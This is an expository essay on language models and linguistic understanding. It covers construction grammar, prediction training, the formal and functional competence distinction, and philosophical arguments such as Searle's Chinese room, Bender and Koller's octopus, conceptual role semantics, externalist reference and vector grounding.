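# Language Models, Construction Grammar and Linguistic Understanding

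## Language models, constructions and the question of understanding

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words or pieces of words, given the surrounding text. These models now hold conversations, write essays and answer questions fluently. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this fluency amounts to understanding. Part of the disagreement is about how the models acquired it, since they learned by predicting text, whereas children learn to speak among people who want things from them.

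Construction grammar is a family of linguistic theories whose supporters hold that people learn the grammar of their language from the language they encounter, without an innate grammar to guide them. A language model that learns grammar from text alone seems to support that view, but some of the same linguists doubt that the model resembles a human speaker in the ways that matter.

### Prediction training

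A language model reads and predicts text as a sequence of tokens, which are sometimes whole words and sometimes pieces of words. Common words usually get their own token, while the software splits rarer words according to frequency statistics, without regard to their grammar. Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues (2024), in *Construction Grammar and Language Models*, give the example of *hyperactive*, which is split into "h", "yper" and "active".

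Prediction training, also called pretraining, adjusts a model so that it better predicts existing text. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) describe a procedure in which the model predicts the next word at each position in a body of text and is then changed to reduce its error. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. GPT models predict each token from the tokens before it. BERT, a 2018 Google model that appears in much of the linguistic research, instead predicts tokens hidden inside a passage from the words on both sides.

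The error, or training loss, is the average negative log probability of each token given its context. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, and a model that reads from left to right:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and a great deal if the probability was near zero. If the model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. If training raises the middle probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the average falls to 0.54. For every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the network), the training software works out whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly and moves on to more text. The formula has no term for grammar, meaning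 or truth, so whatever a model learns about them at this stage, it learns because they help to predict tokens.

Chatbots have also gone through post-training, which shapes how they respond to people. In one common form, people rank several responses to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. The linguist Adele Goldberg, in *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models* (2024), attributes much of the leap in conversational ability around 2022 to this step. She cites a result by Ouyang and colleagues in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model with such training outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without it. Evidence that a chatbot can do something is therefore not necessarily evidence that the model learned it from prediction.

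### Constructions

A construction is a learned pairing of a linguistic form with a meaning or function. Words are constructions, and so are patterns with hardly any fixed words. The examples below come from Goldberg's inventories of constructions, most as adapted in *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023).

| Construction | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word | fixed | *banana* |
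| Word with an open slot | verb + *-ing* | *working* |
| Idiom with an open slot | *jog* someone's *memory* | *She jogged his memory* |
| Pattern with few fixed words | *the* X-er, *the* Y-er | *The bigger they come, the harder they fall* |
| Ditransitive | subject, verb, two objects | *He baked her a muffin* |

The last two rows matter most to the theory. Baking does not involve giving, yet *He baked her a muffin* implies that he meant her to have it. Construction grammarians attribute that sense of transfer to the sentence pattern itself. *The X-er, the Y-er* has two instances of *the* that do not behave like ordinary articles, a comparative in each half, and the meaning that one quantity changes with the other. A learner could not predict this pattern from general rules about articles and comparatives. In *She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino*, a common example in the field, the sentence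 pattern gives *sneeze* an object and the meaning of moving something, neither of which it normally has.

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts generative grammar, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, with usage-based theories. Generative theories assume that speakers memorise a minimal stock of signs and a small set of rules for combining them, while usage-based theories hold that speakers retain and organise rich information about each use of language they meet. Most construction grammarians today take the usage-based view, though Goldberg notes that not all of them stress it and that she came to it gradually. On her account, a person's entire knowledge of a language is one network of constructions, with no boundary between dictionary and grammar. *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (2026)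 adds that constructionists think these networks differ from person to person and keep changing.

In Goldberg's account, speakers learn sentence patterns from memories of use. Every utterance leaves an imperfect trace, traces that share form and function overlap, and the resulting cluster is a construction. If a speaker has heard a pattern in only a narrow range of contexts, the cluster stays narrow, and more varied experience lets the speaker extend it more freely. Frequency also affects meaning. The verb *give* heads roughly half of all English ditransitives, and Goldberg proposes that the pattern has taken on its meaning and that this is why *bake* can take a recipient in that pattern. Speakers can also learn from what they do not hear. English speakers say *the boy is asleep* but avoid *the asleep boy*, although adjectives of this kind share no meaning that would rule them out before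 a noun. Usage-based linguists say speakers learn this from hearing such adjectives in one position but not the other.

Goldberg holds that listeners form expectations, and that mismatches between what they expect and what they hear fine-tune the network. This part of her account closely resembles prediction training. The rest has no obvious counterpart in the loss function, since her learners also infer what other people intend, and follow a community's conventions because they are inclined to do as others do.

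### "Hazard a guess"

Goldberg illustrates how detailed this knowledge is with the phrase *hazard a guess*. It occurs only 187 times in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which contains about a billion words. The verb *hazard* is also rare, but *a guess* follows it about 49% of the time. No one could work out that percentage from the rules of English or a dictionary definition of *hazard*.

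People have nonetheless learned to pair *hazard* with *a guess*. Goldberg reports that when 20 adults had to continue the sentence *I can't try to hazard…*, roughly half supplied *a guess*. That much agreement shows that they knew the pairing, but a sample of 20 is too small to estimate the proportion precisely, so the near match with 49% deserves little weight.

They have not stored a fixed string either, since the corpus also contains *hazard guesses*, *hazard a wild guess* and *one can only now hazard an educated guess*. The verb is associated with guessing even when the noun is missing. For example, one speaker in the corpus declines to "hazard a particular percentage" but then makes a guess.

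Minimising the training loss pushes a model to learn the same statistic. Theverb *hazard* can be followed by *a guess* or by something else. If a model gives *a guess* a probability of 0.1, its average loss over many occurrences is 1.18. At 0.9 the average is 1.23. The average is lowest, at 0.69, when the model's probability equals the true frequency of 0.49. (A real model predicts *a* and then *guess*, but the logarithms of the two probabilities add up.) The variants also affect the model's predictions. Goldberg, drawing on work by Jonathan Dunn, points out that a rise in uncertainty about the next word signals an open slot, while the spread of likely words shows what may fill it. After *hazard a*, the likely words include *guess* but also *wild* and *educated*.

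The arithmetic shows what training rewards, but a model with limited parameters and few examples of a rare verb may not fully learn it. Even if it does, the person and the model agree about a frequency, but the person also knows what guessing is, that a hazarded guess has little evidence behind it, and that someone who offers one would rather not be held to it.

### Four senses of understanding

Only some of what the person knows concerns the form of the phrase, but people use the word "understanding" for all of it. The word covers at least four things, which need to be distinguished.

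English speakers reject *a days* but accept *a beautiful five days in New York*, an example from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023). Knowing which of these phrases English allows is a limited but real understanding of grammatical form.

A speaker may also draw the right inferences. Someone who hears *the better the syntax, the better the semantics* and then learns that the syntax has improved should conclude that the semantics has improved too.

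How words refer to the world, as *lion* refers to lions, is a separate matter. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's (2026) *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, the cognitive scientists Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that nobody knows what concepts are, but insist that the concept of a lion must supply some procedure for telling whether a thing is a lion.

Finally, a listener may recognise what a speaker intends. Goldberg's example is a request for a drink. The same sentence probably means water, juice or milk when a small child says it, and something stronger when an adult says it at a bar.

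A person can have one of these abilities without another. A proofreader can correct the verbs in a physics paper that she cannot follow. A logic student who reads that all blicks are daxes and that Tim is a blick can conclude that Tim is a dax without knowing what a dax is. A traveller who doesn't speak the local language can see that the shopkeeper wants to be paid. None of the four abilities is the same as conscious experience, so a system could understand in any of these senses whether or not it is conscious.

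Much of the literature uses a coarser division, introduced by Mahowald and colleagues, between formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, and it draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social understanding. The division is based on evidence about the brain. In scanning studies, a network of regions responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow computer code or think about other people's mental states. People with global aphasia have lost almost all their language, yet some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations.

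That evidence shows that the two competences are separate in people. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether they are also separate in a machine. Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly reached human-level formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. Models acquired formal skills from prediction training alone, but often needed extra training for functional ones. The judgement covers models up to GPT-4, so their findings on functional competence are a poor guide to later systems.

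*Large Language Models* (2023) compares the distinction between formal and functional competence with an older one, by Bender and Koller, between linguistic form and meaning outside language. The two distinctions do not quite match, because Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and the way those meanings combine in a sentence, as formal competence. They count only general knowledge of concepts and the world as functional. A model with full formal competence would therefore already have some grasp of meaning, though not yet of reference or of what speakers intend.

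The division is even more awkward for construction grammar, whose basic unit combines form and meaning. Mahowald and colleagues illustrate their distinction with *the X-er, the Y-er*, a construction whose form models recognised, though they had trouble with the inference about syntax and semantics. They describe this as knowing how to use the construction without necessarily having access to its meaning. By a construction grammarian's definition, a learner in that position has learned only half of the construction. In another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Capone and Lenci make a more general objection, arguing that linguistics studies how forms map to meanings, whereas language models capture a stream of forms and only as much meaning as its statistics reveal.

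### Doubts about cognitive plausibility

Cognitive plausibility is how closely a model's input, learning, structure and processing match what researchers know of human minds. Tayyar Madabushi and Romain, with Petar Milin and Dagmar Divjak, wrote their chapter for *The Cambridge Handbook of Construction Grammar* partly to address reservations that construction grammarians may have. The chapter lists three criticisms as the most frequent from cognitive linguistics, the wider school that includes construction grammar.

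The first objection is that language models train on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears. With that much data, a model might produce fluent sentences by reusing stored fragments where a child has to generalise. Its fluency would then be weaker evidence that it has anything like a child's knowledge of language.

Another complaint is that language models have too many parameters, or adjustable numbers. Futrell and Mahowald report, and reject, a related argument from critics of neural networks, who compare them to Ptolemaic astronomy. Ptolemy's astronomers could reproduce the path of any planet by adding enough epicycles, or circles upon circles, but this did not explain why planets move. The critics argue that a network with enough parameters might similarly match the patterns of language without explaining them.

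The remaining criticism is that the models' architecture and built-in assumptions are cognitively implausible. Engineers designed the models to perform well and, as the chapter acknowledges, did not intend the layers of a model like BERT to parallel the human mind. The odd pieces into which *hyperactive* is split are a minor example of this implausibility.

The chapter presents these doubts in order to answer them. It argues that models can learn much about grammar from far less text, that even large models have fewer parameters than a brain has synapses, and that a system need not be cognitively plausible to generate and understand language.

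Usage-based linguists make a fourth criticism. The computational linguists Bastian Bunzeck and Sina Zarrieß, with Stefan Hartmann and the child-language researcher Elena Lieven, state it in *No usage-based linguistics without language use* (2026), also a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald. They grant that models are very good at finding patterns in language, and that this fits usage-based ideas, but they object that the models lack interaction. Children work out what a form means by attending to the same things as another person and reading that person's intentions. The commentary argues that language models treat language as a probability distribution over strings, whereas usage-based linguists see it as a way of acting in the social world. It mentions post-training on dialogues but still finds the social grounding missing.

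The four criticisms challenge more than one kind of understanding. Those about quantity of text, size and architecture concern whether a model learns and works as a person does, and someone could accept all three while holding that the model draws correct inferences. The criticism about interaction is more serious because, on the usage-based account, interaction provides the conditions under which words come to refer to things and listeners come to recognise intentions.

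Construction grammarians disagree on this question. Goldberg once doubted that a model trained only on text could converse like a person, but changed her mind after ChatGPT. Bunzeck and colleagues cite her among those who overstate what the models imply for usage-based linguistics. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* takes a third position, that a model must master constructions because they are a property of the language it has to predict, but need not "think" in constructions just because people do.

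Positions outside construction grammar do not divide neatly either. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentators, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reject the idea that models cannot be linguistically competent merely because they are statistical models that learn from strings. This answers critics who think strings can teach nothing of interest, but it is a weaker reply to Bunzeck and colleagues, who object to what strings leave out. Another commentary on the same target article, *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), maintains that "What counts is use!" and that the models meet this standard. It takes use to mean competent performance with language, whereas Bunzeck and colleagues, who also judge models by use, take it to mean taking part in a social life and conclude that the models fail.

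## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

Because prediction training gives a model only text, some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that it cannot learn what words mean, however well it predicts them. Others argue that text carries more information about meaning than it seems to, or that words keep their reference when a machine repeats them. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues wrote that they knew of no definitive reason why future models could not understand language, though they did not think it obvious that such models could. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), roughly half thought that training on text alone could give a model some non-trivial understanding of language.

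### The Chinese room and the dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a library of rule books. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up which characters to send back, and the answers read like a native speaker's. Searle's argument has three steps:

1. The person in the room follows the rules perfectly but understands no Chinese.
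2. A computer running a program also does nothing but follow rules for manipulating symbols.
3. If following the rules does not make the person understand Chinese, it cannot make a computer understand it.

Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Searle's argument is weakest where it infers that the computer doesn't understand from the fact that the person doesn't. Critics reply that the person is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the person does not, just as a speaker understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule books, leave the room and still understand nothing. His critics think this only moves the process into the person's head, and that the person's ignorance is still no evidence about whether that process understands Chinese.

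Searle's Chinese room argument has little to do with learning from text, whoever is right about it. The person in the room wouldn't understand Chinese wherever the rule books came from, even if a machine that had spent years among Chinese speakers produced them. Searle also grants that the answers are good, so the room handles grammar and inference correctly. The person most obviously lacks the experience of grasping the characters, which none of the four senses of understanding requires.

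Ten years later the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. He called this narrower question the symbol grounding problem. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

1. A dictionary explains words only by means of other words.
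2. A learner who knows none of them can only go from one unfamiliar shape to the next.
3. A program that has access only to symbols is in the same position.

It follows, according to Harnad, that the program's symbols have no meaning of their own and borrow what meaning they have from human interpreters.

Harnad had in mind classical AI programs, whose symbols and rules programmers wrote by hand. For a language model, the argument depends on whether a vast body of text is any better than a dictionary as a source of meaning. Text contains more than a dictionary does, including stories, instructions, arguments, and a record of how often words appear near each other. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Scholars have deciphered dead languages from written texts, though Harnad pointed out that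 they already knew other languages and the world that the texts described.

All this extra information is still about how words relate to other words. The dictionary argument therefore casts doubt on whether a learner can get reference from text, but little doubt on whether it can learn inference. A learner might work out from the dictionary that a second word applies to everything the first applies to, without ever finding out that the first means *dog* and the second *animal*.

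### The octopus

The most influential argument about language models comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). The paper defines meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and communicative intents, the purposes for which people speak. This relation is a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where each pair (e, i) matches an expression e with an intent i that it can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

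A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays constant across contexts. The listener first works out s, then uses knowledge of the situation and the speaker to infer i. In *Never ask two China trips to the same party*, for example, the conventional meaning of *China trip* is a journey, and the listener must infer that the speaker means a person who has recently been to China. As Millière and Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), philosophers in the tradition of Paul Grice similarly distinguish linguistic meaning from speaker meaning.

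The argument is then short:

1. Meaning relates linguistic forms to something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict strings observes only forms.
3. Forms alone do not carry enough information for a learner to discover how they relate to anything else.

Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only to predict strings cannot learn meaning. Their definition of meaning is not enough to prove this, since someone could accept it and still think that what people want to say leaves traces in what they write. The argument therefore depends on the claim that forms alone carry too little information, which Bender and Koller support with a story.

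Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O has no idea what *rope* or *coconut* refers to, but it has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A is satisfied because A supplies the meaning. Bender and Koller say O would fail when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks.

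Bender and Koller use the story to make two separate claims. The first is that O's replies would eventually expose the deception. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, the bear emergency as a prompt, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They argued that people constantly form new intents, so a learner without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. The performance of later models has not supported this claim. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that models now converse on virtually any topic and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. They also cite research showing that models can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text absent from their training data. Today's chatbots differ somewhat from the octopus because they have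 had post-training and have been trained on far more text than two islanders' messages, though Bender and Koller held that the quantity of text makes no difference.

The other claim is that O could not pick out a coconut if shown one. Good advice about bears does not refute this. Bender and Koller argue similarly about machine translation. If a system trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as accurately as one trained on matched translations, they would infer that accurate translation does not require understanding. This reasoning protects their argument from evidence about performance, but understanding defined this way explains less and less of what fluent speakers do.

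By Bender and Koller's definition, the octopus cannot recognise intentions, and the coconut example shows that it also lacks reference. They do accept that models pick up similarities between words, which they call an incomplete reflection of meaning. They also limit their argument to systems trained only on string prediction. A model whose training includes other information, such as labels marking whether one sentence follows from another, might learn some aspects of meaning.

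### What assertions give away

Bender and Koller's argument is easier to test on programming languages, where meaning is exact. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any data from running it, and must then predict the output of a new program. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous because the training data contain nothing about what programs do.

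Colleagues pointed out to them that real code includes unit tests, lines that state what a piece of code should return for a particular input. They replied that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This reply underrates what a model can learn from prediction. The model is trained to predict a line such as *assert add(2, 3) == 5* like any other line, without needing to be told that it is a test, and it will predict the *5* more reliably across thousands of such lines if it develops some way of adding.

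In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied mathematically how much a learner could get from such assertions. The learner only had to build representations that preserve relations of meaning, such as which expressions are equivalent, and did not have to find out what the expressions stand for.

Whether meaning can be learned from text alone depends on the language. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, assertions about which expressions are equal are enough. In arithmetic without variables, a learner told that 2 + 3 equals 5 and that 4 + 1 equals 5 can group all three expressions together, and they will remain equal in every later context. But if an expression's value can change with context, the task can become uncomputable, meaning that no general procedure is guaranteed to complete it. For example,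 *x + 1* equals 4 after the instruction *x = 3* and 8 after *x = 7*. Two expressions containing *x* may have the same value in every context a learner has seen but different values in the next one.

Natural languages are full of expressions whose reference varies with context, such as *I*, *here* and *the dog*. Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions do not give a learner enough information to emulate meaning fully. This standard is demanding because it requires guaranteed exact success for a whole class of languages. A learner could fall short of it and still get most equivalences right. Their learner also has no information about why people say what they say.

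### How prediction can reveal entailment

A later theorem adds an assumption about exactly that. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, assume that the training text comes from cooperative speakers, who say what they believe, try to be informative and avoid wasting words. They also assume an ideal model, one that has learned the exact probability of every text. Under these assumptions, sentence x entails sentence y when the following two ratios are equal:

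p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

The right-hand side compares how often speakers repeat *y* straight after saying it with how often they stop. The repetition tells the listener nothing, so this is the rate at which speakers say *y* when it is redundant. If *x* entails *y*, adding *y* after *x* is just as redundant, and the rate is the same. If *x* does not entail *y*, adding *y* can tell the listener something new, and speakers add it more often.

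Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ideal model has learned these rates:

| The speaker has said | and adds | For every 1,000 times the speaker stops |
|---|---|---|
| *Kim has a dog* | *Kim has a dog* | 2 |
| *Kim has a terrier* | *Kim has a dog* | 2 |
| *Kim has a terrier* | *Kim has a terrier* | 2 |
| *Kim has a dog* | *Kim has a terrier* | 30 |

Speakers add *Kim has a dog* after *Kim has a terrier* no more often than they repeat *Kim has a dog* after itself, so one can infer that having a terrier entails having a dog. They add *Kim has a terrier* after *Kim has a dog* fifteen times as often as they repeat *Kim has a terrier* after itself, so one can infer that having a dog does not entail having a terrier. Someone who saw the same frequencies with *blick* in place of *terrier* and *dax* in place of *dog* could still infer that anyone with a blick has a dax, but could not tell whether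 blicks and daxes are terriers and dogs or tulips and flowers.

The theorem therefore contradicts Bender and Koller's claim that meaning cannot be learned from form alone, but only for entailment, which is one important part of meaning. People's intentions affect which sentences they write one after another, so a model can learn from the sequence which sentences entail which, though it still cannot learn what words refer to.

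The theory is harder to apply to actual text and models, because training gives only rough probability estimates for very rare sequences, and sentences are almost never repeated immediately. Merrill and other colleagues tried the idea on trained models in a 2024 follow-up, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* A similar test identified entailments well above chance, but entailed sentences tended to be more likely to follow, whereas the theory predicted they would be less likely. People often state what follows from what they have just said, for example when they explain something. Text does seem to contain information about entailment, but a model in which speakers never waste words predicts the wrong pattern.

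### Meaning as conceptual role

A model that has learned how words and sentences relate to one another may already have learned much of what they mean. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend this view in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They draw on conceptual role theories, which hold that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts.

1. The meaning of a concept lies largely in its role among other concepts.
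2. Text contains rich evidence about these roles, because people use their concepts when they write.
3. Prediction training leads a model to develop internal states that stand in similar relations.

Piantadosi and Hill conclude that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They argue that meaning lies in the roles concepts play, since some words make sense without a straightforward referent. People know what *perpetual motion machine* means although no such machine exists, and nobody learned *justice* by having someone point to it. Whether a model's internal states play such roles is an empirical question, which they say researchers can answer only by examining how those states relate to one another. On their view, therefore, a model's training data and prediction objective, the two things Bender and Koller argue from, cannot show that it lacks meaning.

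The theory works best for words such as *and*. Someone who infers both *it is cold* and *it is wet* from *it is cold and wet*, and who also infers the combined sentence from the two parts, arguably knows everything about what *and* means. The meanings of comparatives such as *larger* also depend heavily on inference. Many grammatical constructions are more like these words than like *coconut*. *The X-er, the Y-er* expresses a relation between two changing quantities, and much of its meaning is what a listener can conclude from it. If so, a model could learn a good deal about constructions from text even if it learned nothing about reference.

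The theory has more trouble with ordinary nouns. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves just like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have drawn the same inferences from the word *water*, although they were talking about different substances. So a word can have the same conceptual role on both planets but refer to different things.

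Millière and Buckner list further objections. If a concept's meaning depends on its whole network of relations, a change anywhere in the network could change every meaning. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed the theory, required conceptual roles to connect sensory input with behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. He also questioned whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to determine that content. Finally, a model might reproduce the statistical patterns that inferences leave in text without being bound by those inferences, as a person who accepts a premise is bound to accept what follows from it. Experiments can partly test this last objection. If a model draws the right conclusion from a combination of sentences that no one has written before, it must be doing more than repeating familiar sequences, though a critic may still deny that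 it is answerable to reasons.

### Reference inherited from a community

Twin Earth is a problem for conceptual role theories but supports a different defence of language models. According to externalists, what a word refers to depends largely on things outside the speaker's mind. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to spell *Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete*. Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants have said nothing about anybody.

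Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to the history of the name. Luke got it from an article, whose writer got it from other people, and the chain of use goes back to Peano himself. Luke's knowledge cannot explain the difference, because the one sentence he has read about Peano was wrong, and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Putnam made a similar point about trees. People who cannot tell elms from beeches still say something false when they point to an elm and call it a beech, because the word refers to what the community, and especially its experts, use it for.

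Applied to language models, the argument runs:

1. A word's reference depends on the history of its use in a community and does not require the speaker to have experience of the thing, true beliefs about it or the ability to recognise it.
2. The words in a model's training text have such histories.
3. A language model belongs to the community in whatever way it takes to continue them.

If all three are true, the model's words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen think the crucial question is whether the model belongs to the speech community, and they do not claim to have settled it. In favour of the models, they note that chatbots use language in ordinary ways. They also imagine a man named Izzy who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a screen of text that he learns to use fluently. They expect most people would say that Izzy has joined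 the speech community and can refer to Peano. The comparison is persuasive in showing that isolation need not prevent reference, but it gives weaker support for counting models as members of the community, because Izzy is a human being who wants to leave the chamber.

Most of the later debate is about intentions. A speaker who picks up a name may have to intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some implicit intention of this kind may be necessary and leave open whether language models can have one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects more firmly that even if speakers can refer to a thing without knowing its nature, as they can according to externalism, it doesn't follow that they can refer without intending to. The paper also argues that any expression has many possible interpretations, and that only a speaker's intentions and other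 attitudes can select one. It claims that language models lack such attitudes and concludes that their outputs mean nothing.

Millière and Buckner survey several recent attempts to explain how words can have meaning without a speaker's intention. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can take the place of intention, because training makes the model continue existing patterns of use. Pepp (2025) holds that mechanical repetition can pass on a word's reference, and cites children and involuntary speech. Borg (2025) thinks that models defer to the linguistic community, which gives their sentences standard meanings even though the models have no original thoughts to express. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) treat models as a cultural technology whose outputs derive their meaning from human text.

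On this last account, a model resembles a library or a photocopier. A photocopy of Luke's message is still about Peano, though no one thinks the photocopier understands it. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models, unlike photocopiers, can invent names, for example when one draws a picture out of typed characters and then names its parts. No chain of earlier use connects such a name to anything. They suggest that a model may have the necessary intentions if attributing beliefs and intentions to it is the most workable way to explain its behaviour. Pepp appeals to something simpler, a capacity to have a particular object in mind.

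Even if the externalists are right that a language model's words can refer, it doesn't follow that the model can tell what those words apply to. Mandelkern and Linzen defend only the claim about reference. They say explicitly that Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and things, whereas their own question is whether the model's words stand in that relation. Both pairs could be right, since the octopus's word *coconut* might refer to coconuts even though the octopus could not recognise one.

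The externalists also disagree with Piantadosi and Hill about where to look for evidence. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published in 2021), Cappelen and Dever call it wrong-headed to look for reference in a system's internal computations, because reference consists of relations to the outside world. Piantadosi and Hill look for meaning only inside the model. The two approaches are compatible if they concern different senses of understanding, with internal relations supporting inference and external history fixing reference.

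### The vector grounding problem

Another position combines internal states with external history. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; revised journal version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière apply Harnad's question to vectors, asking whether a model's internal states can be about anything in the world, regardless of whether a person interprets them. They first distinguish five things that researchers call grounding.

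| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of *dog* to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | remembered sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | other words, such as *pet* and *furry* |
| Communicative | another speaker's use of the word in conversation |
| Epistemic | a store of facts about dogs |

A model trained on text easily acquires relational grounding. It can also have epistemic grounding, through a database or through facts encoded in its parameters during training. A chatbot that asks a user to clarify a request is at least attempting communicative grounding. Sensorimotor grounding, Harnad's own solution, requires more than text. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of these four answers the question, because each connects one representation with another. A remembered image of a dog needs a link to dogs just as much as the word does. Words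 like *and* need no such link, because they do not stand for things in the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text-trained models can have referential grounding, drawing on theories of representation from philosophy and cognitive science. The most influential of these theories borrow an account of functions from the philosophy of biology. Hearts make a noise and pump blood, but their function is to pump, because hearts exist today as a result of past hearts' pumping. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to internal states.

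1. A state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and some process of selection has preserved it because it does so.
2. A model's states carry information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote the training text.
3. Training preserves some of these states because they track the world.

So some of a model's states, and the outputs they help to produce, refer to things in the world. The requirement of selection allows for mistakes, because a state with the function of tracking something can fail to track it, whereas a mere effect cannot be wrong. The model is linked to these things indirectly, through other people's writing, but most people can think about enriched uranium even though their link to it is also indirect.

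The claim about what training preserves is the difficult step, because prediction training rewards a model only for predicting the right token. Coelho Mollo and Millière address this by turning to post-training. Suppose a model gives some probability to *Sydney* as the capital of Australia and some to *Canberra*, and judges who care only about truth prefer *Canberra*. Further training then makes the preferred answer more likely. If this happens for many questions, training strengthens whatever internal states help the model produce true answers. The model's success now depends on facts about Australia rather than on which word comes next in a text.

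Grindrod (2024) objects that it would be odd if post-training, a relatively marginal procedure, gave the models meaning when pretraining accounts for most of what makes them impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness is irrelevant, because simple animals have meaningful internal states and a complex system might produce impressive output without any. That is a fair answer, but it implies that grounding would extend only to areas where post-training emphasised accuracy.

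A more serious difficulty is that real judges rank answers by what they believe and like, not by truth. If most judges wrongly thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the same procedure would strengthen the states that led to *Sydney*. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model can represent the world without being accurate, because representation depends on having the right function, not on performing it perfectly. But where judges share a mistake, it is unclear whether the function is to track the truth or to win the judges' approval.

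They argue more tentatively that prediction alone is sometimes enough to learn meaning. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model with limited parameters may predict text more efficiently if it keeps track of the situation. Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its internal states encoded which squares held the current player's pieces, which held the opponent's and which were empty. When researchers changed the state for one square from the opponent's to the current player's, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

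The Othello experiment shows clearly that predicting strings can produce an internal model of what the strings describe. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn about physical objects such as coconuts from text, because the moves in an Othello game completely determine the position, so everything the model had to learn was implicit in the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are unusual because they have fixed rules and clear success conditions, and they expect prediction to ground a general language model only in limited areas.

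Their theory is also of limited value for questions about understanding. If an untrained model's random starting parameters happened to match those of a fully trained model, the two would give identical answers to every question. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the untrained model's states would refer to nothing, because no process selected them. Reference in this sense makes no difference to what a model can do at that moment, so no test of behaviour could detect it.

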